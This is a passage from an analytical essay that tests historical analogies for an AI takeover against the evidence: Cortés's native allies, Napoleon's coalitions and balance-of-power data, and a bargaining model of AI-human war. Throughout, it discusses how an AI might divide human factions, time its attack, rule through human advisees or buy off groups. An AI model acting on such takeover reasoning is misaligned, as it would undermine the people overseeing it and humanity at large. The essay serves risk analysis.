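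Che and colleagues find the same jump whether the victims divide whenever their beliefs could justify it or sometimes resist together, because even in the second case joint resistance is very unlikely just above that cost. But the same costs and beliefs are also consistent with reliably united resistance. If everyone expects the bystander to join, the attacker stays away. Even an analyst who knew every cost and probability in the example could not say whether aggression would be almost certain or absent. Division makes the outcome harder to predict here because the outcome depends on what the victims expect of each other.

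Che and colleagues write about states, but a government watching an AI attack somebody else's company would have to make the same inference. If the attack looked like an isolated malfunction, the government might stay out, just as states have stayed out of what looked like a limited border dispute. Che and colleagues find that a bystander may also hold back because it expects allies to protect it later. A mutual defense treaty can persuade the bystander to help by penalizing members that stay out, even if the bystander still doubts that it is next. But the treaty has to exist before the attack, when a complacent state sees the least reason to sign.

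### How good is the evidence?

Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary. Their military examples are Napoleon's first Italian campaign, the Ottoman defeat in the First Balkan War, and Operation Compass, in which 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians in North Africa during the Second World War. The Italian positions were too far apart to support each other.

Operation Compass is a useful check on the formula because the divided side was much larger. Counting only soldiers, s was 0.24. With R = 1 and the British as a single part, the formula favors the Italians unless they had at least nine parts. If the stronger force always wins, five parts are enough to make them lose. Park and Tegmark don't estimate m, s or R for any of these wars, so almost any result would fit. They also picked wars in which the divided side lost. A fair test would also count divided sides that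 won and united sides that lost.

The political examples have the same weakness. Packaging companies created Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements against littering shifted the blame for waste from producers to individuals. Park and Tegmark say this split environmentalists between those who wanted to clean up now and those who wanted less packaging. They also list remarks by AI-industry leaders that could encourage each of the five weaknesses. For complacency, they quote Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Other choices are more doubtful. For defeatism, they cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. His argument concerns rivalry between developers, and someone could accept it and still think a joint agreement would work. Park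 and Tegmark acknowledge that the remarks don't prove an intention to divide anyone.

Their best example of people uniting early is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 146 days and won protections against AI. The actors won a contract soon afterward. Park and Tegmark credit the writers' sense of urgency, but the writers also had a union and could stop production, which most people whose jobs AI threatens cannot do.

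Later research bears on the model's premises rather than its formula. Park and Tegmark start from the infighting between people who emphasize AI's present harms and people who emphasize future ones. If attention to one took attention from the other, the two camps would have a real conflict of interest. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about the future remained highly concerned about present problems. That makes an alliance between the camps look more feasible, but it doesn't show that members would make the sacrifice that helping requires in the model.

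Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. They suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. In Park and Tegmark's terms, misjudging growth would make people complacent, and seeing no personal stake would make them naive. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. A movement built on those concerns might unite more people sooner, but some could leave once they had won protection for their own jobs, as a union might after winning a good contract.

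## Cortés and the enemies of the Aztecs

Between 1519 and 1521, a Spanish expedition under Hernán Cortés and tens of thousands of local allies destroyed the Aztec Empire, in which three city-states collected tribute from much of central Mexico. The largest, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants. The local allies did most of the fighting. Park and Tegmark's model excludes this kind of help, since people in it may refuse to help their own side but never fight for the other one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, has used the conquest to argue that an AI could take over the world even if it started with a tiny share of its resources.

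### From the landing to the siege

Cortés landed near present-day Veracruz in April 1519 with about 500 men. The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, had ordered him only to explore and trade, so Cortés scuttled his ships to stop Velázquez's supporters from sailing home. The Totonacs, who resented Aztec taxes, told him about Tlaxcala, a city-state that had kept the Aztecs out for decades. *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* reports that the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for about 20 days before making peace and adding 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to his force. According to HistoryNet, only about 2,000 Tlaxcalans, including porters and cooks, entered Tenochtitlan with him that November.

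Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, let the Spaniards into his capital. Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, thinks he could not risk a battle outside it. The Spaniards had been winning on open ground, and the surrounding towns put up with Aztec rule in exchange for peace. Heavy losses so close to home would have encouraged them to rebel. The threat of revolt therefore protected Cortés before most of the Aztecs' enemies had joined him. The historian Matthew Restall thinks instead that Moctezuma steered the Spaniards through enemy territory to wear them down, then kept them near his zoo as curiosities, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's (2019) review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*.

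In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent an army under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés left some of his men in Tenochtitlan, defeated Narváez on the coast and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the Spaniards in the city massacred Aztec nobles, and its people rose against them. At the end of June the Spaniards fled at night along the causeways. According to Walker, Cortés admitted to losing 154 Spaniards and 2,000 allies, but Townsend puts the Spanish dead at 400 to 600.

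The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, where Cortés ordered a fleet built for the lake. He could launch it because Texcoco, one of the three city-states that had ruled the empire, changed sides. The final siege began in May 1521 and ended on August 13. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts Spaniards at less than 1 percent of the attackers, most of whom were former subjects of the Aztecs.

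These allied cities joined or left Cortés according to who seemed to be winning, and their choices together helped decide who won. In late June the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. They returned in July as the defenders retreated. Townsend notes that in Cortés's own account, the surrounding peoples came back to his side just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows.

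Kokotajlo (2020) says in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that he is not a historian. His troop numbers are largely accurate, but his account of who controlled Tenochtitlan is not, and he gives outside help less weight than Townsend does.

| | Kokotajlo's account | Historians' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Yucatán, about 500 men and 13 horses | Learn: near Veracruz, a few hundred men |
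| Tenochtitlan before the revolt | Cortés ruled through the captive emperor | Townsend: Cortés was probably a guest until about April 1520 |
| Outside help | conquest mostly completed without support from home | Townsend: ten ships with men and supplies between mid-1520 and early 1521 |
| Spaniards at the siege | about 1,000 | Townsend: about 900 at a muster in April 1521 |
| Allies at the siege | 80,000 to 200,000 | Oxford University Press: over 99 percent of the attackers, which implies roughly 100,000 or more |

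Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma a week after arriving in the city. Townsend doubts it, because 500 Spaniards depended on a city of a quarter of a million people for their food, and because Cortés sent nobody word of his success for months. Cortés also had a legal motive for the claim. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed Moctezuma to have submitted before the Aztecs fought back. Townsend thinks Cortés actually arrested Moctezuma later, when Narváez landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose.

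### What the Tlaxcalans wanted, and what they got

Tlaxcala made peace partly out of fear. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten villages, one with over 3,000 houses. But the Tlaxcalans also wanted to end Aztec dominance and raise their own standing. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that a Mesoamerican overlord usually taxed other cities but left their politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the Spaniards to want much more. They saw how strong the Spaniards were but misjudged what a Spanish victory would mean.

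What Cortés promised the Tlaxcalans is uncertain. According to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, he told his king that they had chosen to become vassals, but their rulers offered their daughters in marriage to seal the agreement, which suggests that they saw themselves as partners. Both sides later had reasons to adjust the story. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* explains that Spaniards seeking rewards deliberately understated the size of native forces. The Tlaxcalans responded with a pictorial record of their own services. One Tlaxcalan history shows local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys, but the Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's frontier and fought in the first battles, painted horsemen cutting off people's heads.

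Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. That is only partly true of Tlaxcala, which secured recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. Its warriors kept fighting beside the Spaniards, some as far away as the Philippines. Still, Tlaxcala had helped replace the Aztecs with a more intrusive power. Even a Tlaxcalan who foresaw this might have chosen the alliance, since the alternatives were to fight the Spaniards alone or alongside the Aztecs.

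The Tlaxcalans also used the Spaniards for their own ends. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the combined force massacred the leaders of Cholula, a city that had recently left an alliance with Tlaxcala to join the Aztecs. Restall believes the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre. The peoples of the region did not see themselves as one group, though later writers called the Tlaxcalans traitors. Townsend points out that the local languages had no word for "Indian", because nobody had needed one. People today do think of humanity as a group, and that might discourage some from openly making a separate deal with an AI, but it would not discourage people who did not know they were helping one.

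### A small force with a modest edge

Kokotajlo attributes the conquest to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. To argue that weapons were not enough, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks the Spaniards' advantage was practice, since they had already conquered places such as the Canary Islands, while the Aztecs had never faced such an invader.

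He concludes that it might be enough for an AI to be as cunning and experienced, relative to its enemies, as Cortés was relative to his. It would not need godlike technology or the ability to talk anyone into anything. Humans with AI advisers could defeat humans without them, and by the end the advisers might be the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who rebelled. The humans would not have to be fighting for rule by AI, since a government or company could follow an AI's advice for its own purposes, much as Tlaxcala had its own reasons for marching on Tenochtitlan.

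In Mexico, though, much of the advice went from native people to the Spaniards. Carballo told Learn that native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". According to Restall, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route and a group of Spanish captains made the key decisions. Restall also says that Cortés, supposedly the master strategist, later proved incompetent in Honduras and California. So the locals may have supplied a good part of the cunning that Kokotajlo credits to the invaders, but they did not end up in charge.

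Kokotajlo replies that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since a small force can then win with less. But this holds only if no other advantage took the place of cunning, and Townsend thinks the ships did. They let the Spaniards replace lost men, horses and powder from lands the Aztecs could not reach. The 500 local warriors in the thought experiment would soon have run out of gunpowder. If she is right, the Spaniards were a small force only at first, and the parallel for an AI would depend on whether people could cut it off from further computing power and money.

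Kokotajlo's other cases are Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, seized him in an ambush and gave orders through him. After killing the emperor, Pizarro ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. According to Kokotajlo, Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons. He also depended on local allies, but he did not benefit from a plague or a civil war.

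### Smallpox

Many people think disease defeated the Aztecs. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, for example, says smallpox left them unable to defend themselves. Narváez's expedition brought the disease in 1520, and the epidemic killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor. Historians disagree about how many others died. According to McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1995), the historian Francis Brooks called the outbreak mild and rejected estimates that it killed a third to a half of the population.

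After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added a caveat that a small force could win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying he had read three large books on the subject. He had recorded forecasts in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before reading William Prescott's long nineteenth-century history of Mexico and Peru. He was 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the disease. After reading the book, he did conclude this, and thought the chance might even be above 50 percent.

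His two main reasons were that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before it arrived. Townsend makes the same point about the allies, but equal exposure need not mean equal harm, since a crowded city under siege is especially vulnerable. The second reason rests on the story of Moctezuma's early arrest, which Townsend rejects. A commenter urged Kokotajlo to read Restall instead of Prescott. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes recent historians moving away from popular explanations based on disease, but also from those based on technology, which would not help his argument.

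The order of events gives Kokotajlo better support. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in September 1519, months before smallpox arrived, and stood by him after he fled Tenochtitlan. So Cortés could recruit a large faction without an epidemic, though he may have needed one to win. Albuquerque succeeded without one, but he was capturing ports, a much smaller task than ruling an empire.

### The conquests that failed or took centuries

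Kokotajlo also considers whether he simply picked successful conquerors. He thinks he didn't, because all three came from one small region within a few decades, and because the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas. The first two cases led him to expect a third, and he had not heard of Albuquerque until he looked for one. However, he looked only for another success, and the cases aren't independent, since Pizarro interviewed Cortés beforehand and followed a similar plan.

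The commenter who recommended Restall supplied some of the missing cases. The Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China, and in India they were one minor power among many. The Spaniards had much less success against the Maya. The commenter considers the Maya more resilient because they were already fragmented, and some of their city-states held out until the end of the seventeenth century.

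If the commenter is right about the Maya, division can protect people from conquest. In the Inca Empire, Pizarro could capture one man whose orders others would follow, and in the Aztec Empire, Cortés could recruit resentful subjects. The Maya had no single ruler to seize and no empire for their cities to resent. However many factions there are, an invader may find it easiest to conquer people who live under a strong central government that many of them hate.

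### The invaders were divided too

Divisions among the local peoples cannot by themselves explain the Spanish victory, because the Spaniards were divided too. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors in the middle of his conquest. The Portuguese commander Albuquerque took the port of Malacca against a rival's orders and eventually lost his post to political enemies at home. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler came out on top by allying with one group of Europeans against another.

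The Aztecs tried to exploit the division among the Spaniards. Townsend writes that they knew about Narváez's landing and planned to use it, and she thinks the visible split helped set off the revolt. Kokotajlo suggests that the conquistadors were united "in the ways that mattered", but this explains little unless we know which ways those were. Cortés and Narváez may have disagreed only about who should profit from Mexico. Narváez's soldiers could get gold and land by joining Cortés and had little to hope for from an Aztec victory, while the Tlaxcalans could hope to gain a great deal if the Aztecs lost.

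Kokotajlo expects AI systems could conquer the world in the same way even while competing fiercely with each other. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* also assumes rival systems, some of which foresee growing weaker relative to the others. Such a system might strike early, which could make a takeover attempt more likely to happen but less likely to succeed.

### What an observer would have forecast

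In April 1519 Cortés had no major ally, no authority to conquer anything, and one man for every 400 inhabitants of Tenochtitlan alone. To win as he did, he needed the Tlaxcalans to stop fighting him, Moctezuma to let him in, Narváez to lose, the Tlaxcalans to shelter him after his defeat, and Texcoco to change sides. If each step had a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five was about 8 percent. His overall chance of winning was higher, because he could have won in other ways, but an observer at the time who knew both sides' numbers, weapons and politics would still have had good reason to bet against him.

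By July 1520 the forecast depended mostly on what Tlaxcala would do. *How numerous were Cortes's forces and how diseased the Mexicans* quotes Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, who remembered setting out on the next campaign with 420 Spaniards, 4,000 Tlaxcalans and no gunpowder. Suppose Cortés had a 60 percent chance of winning if Tlaxcala stayed with him and a 5 percent chance if it joined the Aztecs, and an observer thought either choice equally likely. The observer's forecast would be 32.5 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.22. If Tlaxcala had been certain to join the Aztecs, the expected error would have been only 0.05. With these invented numbers, the division between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs improved the Spaniards' chances and made the winner harder to predict. An observer who learned what Tlaxcala's rulers intended would have cut the expected error from 0.22 to 0.14.

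The forecast also changes if the question is whether any Spanish expedition would conquer the Aztecs. Townsend considers such a conquest inevitable, since others would have followed Cortés. If ten expeditions each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 89 percent. But the expeditions would not have been independent, because the Aztecs would have learned from each one. Kokotajlo guesses that if the Aztecs had watched the Spaniards for twenty years beforehand, they would probably have crushed Cortés and many larger invasions. He thinks a conquest would then have taken centuries, if it had happened at all.

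Even after Tenochtitlan surrendered in August 1521, an observer could not have been sure who would end up in control. According to Oxford University Press, about a thousand Spaniards were present, and Texcoco and Tlaxcala were the two powers best placed to dominate the region. Spanish conquistadors and their local allies kept fighting in and around the former empire for another 26 years. Someone who had predicted the Aztecs' defeat could still have expected the Tlaxcalans to replace them.

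## Napoleon and the coalitions that finally held together

People who doubt that an AI could take over the world often argue that governments would unite once they saw the danger. Political scientists call this balancing, when factions join forces against whoever threatens to dominate them all. The wars between France and the rest of Europe from 1792 to 1815 are a good test of that argument, because the danger was obvious and every government knew who the enemy was. France's enemies formed five coalitions that failed before the sixth forced Napoleon to abdicate in April 1814.

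### Beaten one at a time

Napoleon made his name in the Italian campaign of 1796 and 1797, which Park and Tegmark use as an example of defeat in detail. They count 38,000 French troops against 52,000 from Austria and Piedmont, a kingdom in northwestern Italy. Napoleon attacked at the point where the two armies met. The Austrians fell back toward their base at Milan and the Piedmontese toward their capital, Turin, so the two armies moved further apart as they retreated. Piedmont agreed to an armistice within three weeks, and Napoleon then had only the Austrians to fight.

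If the two allied armies were equally large, Napoleon had 38,000 men against 26,000 each time. By Park and Tegmark's formula, this division would have cut the allies' chance of winning from 0.78 to 0.21 with the randomness parameter R at 0.25, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 with R at 1. So the campaign supports Park and Tegmark's explanation only if the larger force nearly always won its battles. Napoleon's skill could explain the result just as well.

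France also separated its enemies by treaty. Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, and Austria followed at Campo Formio in 1797. In 1805 an Austrian army surrendered at Ulm before the Russians could reach it. Napoleon then beat the Austrians and Russians together at Austerlitz, and Austria signed the Peace of Pressburg while Russia stayed at war. Prussia had been about to join Austria and Russia, but it accepted the German state of Hanover from Napoleon instead. The next year Prussia learned that he had offered Hanover back to Britain, and it went to war with Austria out of the war and the Russian army still far away. It lost most of its army within weeks. Napoleon defeated the Russians at Friedland in June 1807, and Russia and Prussia made peace at Tilsit in July.

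| Treaty | Who made peace | What they lost | What they got | Major powers still fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campo Formio, 1797 | Austria | Belgium and Lombardy | Venice | Britain |
| Pressburg, 1805 | Austria | Venetia and the Tyrol | Salzburg | Britain and Russia |
| Tilsit, 1807 | Russia and Prussia | about half of Prussia's territory | for Russia, a partnership with France | Britain |

The rulers who signed these treaties had feared France for years, so ignorance of the threat doesn't explain why they signed. A ruler who had just lost an army could keep his throne by signing, and Austria and Prussia were also rivals in Germany. Promises did little to prevent separate treaties. In April 1807 Russia and Prussia pledged at Bartenstein that neither would make peace alone, but less than three months later the tsar signed at Tilsit, two days before the Prussians did. In 1812 Austria and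 Prussia even supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

### What changed in 1813

Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, and Prussia changed sides. World History Encyclopedia's *War of the Sixth Coalition* reports that the Treaty of Kalisch, signed in February 1813, barred Russia and Prussia from negotiating with him separately. Britain provided money and won over Sweden by promising to support its claim to Norway, which belonged to an ally of Napoleon.

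The new coalition still lost its first two big battles. Turner (2003), in *Complexity in Coalition Operations*, a study for the US Army War College, puts much of the blame on its divided command. The nominal commander, the Russian general Wittgenstein, had no authority over two of the Russian forces, and the tsar sometimes gave them orders without telling him. When Wittgenstein chose a place to assemble his army, the tsar sent a general to change it. But Napoleon also had more men. By Turner's figures, he had about 200,000 in the area in April, against a main allied army of 101,000, and 110,000 against 80,000 at Lützen in May, so better command might not have been enough to win.

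Both sides then agreed to an armistice for the summer. Austria offered to mediate, and joined the coalition when Napoleon refused its terms. For the first time, Austria, Prussia, Russia and Britain were fighting him at once.

The allies had also prepared a new way to fight. History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* describes how the tsar, the king of Prussia and the crown prince of Sweden agreed on it after three days of talks. They would have three armies, and if Napoleon marched against one, the others would threaten his supply lines and rear. Austria thought this first version too risky and insisted that any army that met Napoleon in person should retreat while the other two advanced. The allies would instead fight his marshals, the generals who led the rest of his forces.

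This plan exploited the fact that Napoleon could be in only one place. In late August the allies beat his subordinates at Grossbeeren, the Katzbach and Kulm. In the same week the main allied army risked an offensive while he was away, and he returned and defeated it at Dresden. According to History of War, this was the closest he came to a decisive victory that year. In October the allies departed from their plan, brought their armies together at Leipzig and fought him with more than 300,000 men against roughly 200,000. It was the only battle he lost in person during the campaign.

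The plan drew heavily on the lessons of earlier defeats. *Le Operazioni Interforze e Multinazionali nella Storia Militare*, a volume of conference papers on military history, says that Austrian and Prussian planners had studied the failures of previous coalitions and separately reached similar conclusions. The Swedish crown prince, Bernadotte, had been one of Napoleon's marshals. History of War adds that earlier opponents had often tried to capture places, whereas the new plan targeted the French army. By then Napoleon was making the older mistake. Turner notes that Napoleon's spring plan focused on geographic locations, including relieving the besieged port of Danzig, rather than the allied armies.

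Turner gives Austria most of the credit for holding the coalition together. He thinks a coalition needs a dominant partner, and that Prince Schwarzenberg, the Austrian commander, managed three interfering monarchs through tact and persistence. History of War rates Schwarzenberg lower and says the Prussian general Blücher did most to bring about the final concentration at Leipzig. Both could be right, since Schwarzenberg may have kept the allies together while Blücher got them to attack. But Austria also brought a large army, so its entry would probably have mattered a great deal even if Schwarzenberg had been a poor diplomat.

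### The promise at Chaumont

The coalition came under strain again after it invaded France. In February 1814 Blücher let the parts of his army get too far apart, and Napoleon beat them four times in five days. Schwarzenberg retreated and asked for an armistice. Meanwhile, the allies were holding peace talks with Napoleon's envoy, and Austria was more willing than Russia to leave Napoleon on the throne.

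In March the four great powers signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make peace separately. Britain would pay the other three £5 million that year, and the alliance would last for twenty years. The ban on separate peace was no stronger than the one Russia had broken in 1807, but this time an ally that stopped fighting would lose its British money and leave a war that the coalition was winning. The allies entered Paris about three weeks later, so the treaty was never tested by another defeat like Austerlitz.

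The allies nearly split after defeating Napoleon. In January 1815, during the peace congress in Vienna, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Russia and Prussia over a dispute about Poland and Saxony. Napoleon escaped from exile in February, found a copy in Paris and sent it to the tsar, who stayed in the coalition anyway. That June Napoleon again tried to beat two armies separately. He defeated the Prussians at Ligny and expected them to retreat east along their supply line, away from the British. They went north instead, and two days later they reached Waterloo in time to help the British defeat him. In 1796, the Austrians and Piedmontese had retreated along their own supply lines, away from each other.

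The allies learned to unite only after Napoleon had lost most of an army in Russia. When he was strongest, between 1807 and 1812, most of Europe's rulers obeyed or helped him. They united once he had become easier to defeat, whereas people who expect humanity to unite against an AI usually assume that a greater threat will produce more unity.

### How often does balancing work?

Layne mentions a "seemingly ironclad rule" that would-be hegemons, states seeking to dominate all the others, provoke coalitions that defeat them. The rule fits Napoleon, but it comes from the history of modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) checks it against other times and places. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), uses the same design. Its eight case studies include the ancient Middle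 East, India, China, Rome and the Americas before and after Columbus. The contributors ask whether one state came to dominate the others, and whether the others tried to prevent this by forming alliances, building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. In these cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

The volume also draws on a much larger data set. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), it covers more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years, and balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Coalitions may still have defeated most attempts at domination. Suppose one state tries to dominate a system every century, and coalitions defeat four attempts out of five. The system will stay balanced for five centuries on average. If domination then also lasts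 five centuries, the system will be unbalanced half the time. An AI's control might be permanent, and coalitions with the same success rate would have only about a one in three chance of defeating five attempts in a row.

Unlike Napoleon's enemies, the competing states of ancient China had no second chance. They had divided the country for centuries, in a system similar in some ways to Europe's, according to Oxford University Press. Between 230 and 221 BC one of them, Qin, conquered its last six rivals one after another. Dynasties later fell and the country sometimes broke apart, but according to Oxford University Press the old system of many states never returned.

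Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons why balancing fails. A state far from the threat may free-ride on its neighbors' resistance. Governments may also disagree about which power is the threat, and they can help one power by weakening another, as the Tlaxcalans did. In Europe, by contrast, Russia and later the United States repeatedly came in from the edges against the strongest power in the middle. Humanity has no outside power to call on against an AI, except perhaps another AI.

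Not every dominant power in modern history provoked a coalition. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied the last five centuries and found that states often balanced against the leading land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. The more sea power a state had, the more likely others were to ally with it. Levy and Thompson explain that sea powers wanted access to markets more than their rivals' territory. As long as it needed customers, an AI that sold useful services and seized no land might look more like nineteenth-century Britain than like Napoleon.

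*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, also finds strong evidence against the idea that power naturally tends toward balance. It separates theories about whether states balance from theories about whether power ends up balanced. Napoleon's enemies illustrate the distinction, since they balanced against him repeatedly and still lost for nearly twenty years.

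There is better evidence that help matters to the victim of an attack. *War expansion and war outcome* (Gartner and Siverson, 1996) analyzed wars between 1816 and 1975 using probit regression, which estimates how different conditions change the probability of a yes-or-no result, in this case whether the side that started the war won it. Attackers won most often when the war stayed one against one and least often when the target received any help. Gartner and Siverson think this is because attackers choose targets they can defeat alone and expect nobody else to defend. That would also explain why most wars have only two participants.

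Their comparison may exaggerate how much a helper changes the result, because outsiders also choose their wars and may prefer to help a target that already has a good chance. Austria joined the war against Napoleon after his disaster in Russia, so his defeat in 1813 was partly due to the weakness that had made joining attractive. Even so, a potential victim would rather have allies, and the attacker's choice of target suggests that it thinks allies make a difference.

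An AI that could choose when to act would presumably wait until its victims were unlikely to help each other. Human attackers often get this wrong. Lindley and Schildkraut find that the side that started a war won over 70 percent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If a superhuman AI judged its chances better than recent governments have, takeover attempts would be rarer and more likely to succeed, so a long period without an attempt would be weak evidence that people were safe.

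### Whether people would get a second round

The members of the early coalitions survived their defeats and could fight Napoleon again. He wanted money and troops from the countries he defeated, so he usually left them with a government and some kind of army. Prussia spent the years after Tilsit rebuilding its army and copying French methods. A superhuman AI might not need anything from the people it defeated, and it might leave them unable to fight again.

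Repeated attempts could make a weak coalition more likely than not to win eventually, just as further expeditions would have made a Spanish conquest of Mexico more likely. A coalition with an independent 20 percent chance in each round would have a 74 percent chance of winning at least one of six. But extra rounds help little against a far superior opponent. At 1 percent per round, the coalition's chance of winning at least one of six is about 6 percent.

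An AI with a smaller advantage might also have to fight in stages. It might need money before it could obtain enough computers, and it might depend on people to run power stations and factories until it had machines to replace them. Each stage could give people a chance to notice what it was doing and prepare for the next. This is the best reason to think the Napoleonic case is relevant to AI, but it applies only if the AI is just moderately stronger than its opponents or is in a hurry.

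People would still have to recognize that they had lost a round, and in an undeclared contest they might not. The Austrians knew they were at war when they lost at Austerlitz. The AI could also learn between rounds, perhaps faster than a coalition that needed months to agree on a plan.

Learning makes the winner harder to predict from past results. Laplace's rule, a simple way of forecasting from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results so far. After five failed coalitions, it gives the sixth a one-in-seven chance of success. In January 1813, that estimate would have left out both the loss of Napoleon's army and what his enemies had learned from him.

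The allies learned to avoid Napoleon and attack his marshals, who were worse generals than he was. This strategy may not work against an AI, which could run many copies of itself, each as capable as the first, and put one in charge wherever it had forces. Its opponents would have weaker targets only if it relied on people or less capable machines for something essential.

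## Bargaining with one opponent, and buying off many

An AI and humanity might prefer a deal to a war, just as most of Napoleon's enemies made peace with him at least once because a treaty was better for them than another defeat. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines when such deals would fail. It treats each side as one party and sets aside the competing interest groups within a state, partly because nobody can forecast what they will want. But if humanity's factions can each make a separate deal, an AI may be able to get most of them to help it by offering them very little.

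### What each side expects from a war

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. Sides A and B divide resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If A's chance of winning is 0.5 and war destroys 20 percent, each side expects 0.4, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range is always d, because peace saves the share that war would destroy.

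A stronger side gets more, but it still has a reason to settle. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.9 and war again destroys 20 percent, the AI will insist on at least 0.72 and humanity on at least 0.08, which leaves 0.20 to bargain over.

An AI has little reason to settle if it is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. Goldstein says the model has "no application" to people who step on anthills. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.99 and the war destroys 1 percent of what the two sides are fighting over. The AI then expects about 0.98 of the total from war and can get at most about 0.99 from a deal, so a small risk that people would break the deal could outweigh the gain. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. It would apply to a superhuman AI only if the AI still stood to lose a lot by fighting people, for instance because it needed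 their factories and power stations.

### Why they might fight anyway

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 while people put that chance at 0.4, the AI expects to get 0.56 of the resources from war and people expect to get 0.48. These add up to 1.04, so no split can satisfy both. At this level of destruction, no deal is possible when the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than 0.25.

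Goldstein gives seven reasons why the winner would be unusually hard to predict. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a capability test into a chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over data and networks, which has few precedents. Weapons that kill people, such as germs, may not harm a computer. The sides would have no earlier wars against each other to learn from. People understand little about how an AI makes its plans, it may behave differently outside the conditions in which its developers tested it, and it may make decisions much faster than people do.

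Uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal, since two sides that know equally little could both judge the odds to be even and settle. Goldstein accepts this, but he expects people and AI systems to interpret evidence differently, and both sides to bluff. He also thinks many people will regard AI systems as docile and put humanity's chance of winning at 1. In the example, people that confident would demand 0.8 of the resources, which rules out a deal with any AI that puts its own chance of winning above a quarter.

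These seven reasons are compatible with Yudkowsky's confidence that a far stronger AI would win. If one side is much better at everything that decides the war, it hardly matters how well germs work against computers. But a forecaster who doesn't know how strong the AI is has to allow for both the possibility that it is far stronger and the possibility that it isn't.

Two sides that agree on the odds may still fight if the odds are about to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 later, and that present resources are worth 1 and later resources 9. A war now would decide who gets both, and a war at either time would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. If people fight now, they expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If they wait, the AI can insist on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the later resources, which leaves people at most 0.28 × 9 = 2.52. Even if the AI let them have all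 the present resources, they would end up with only 3.52.

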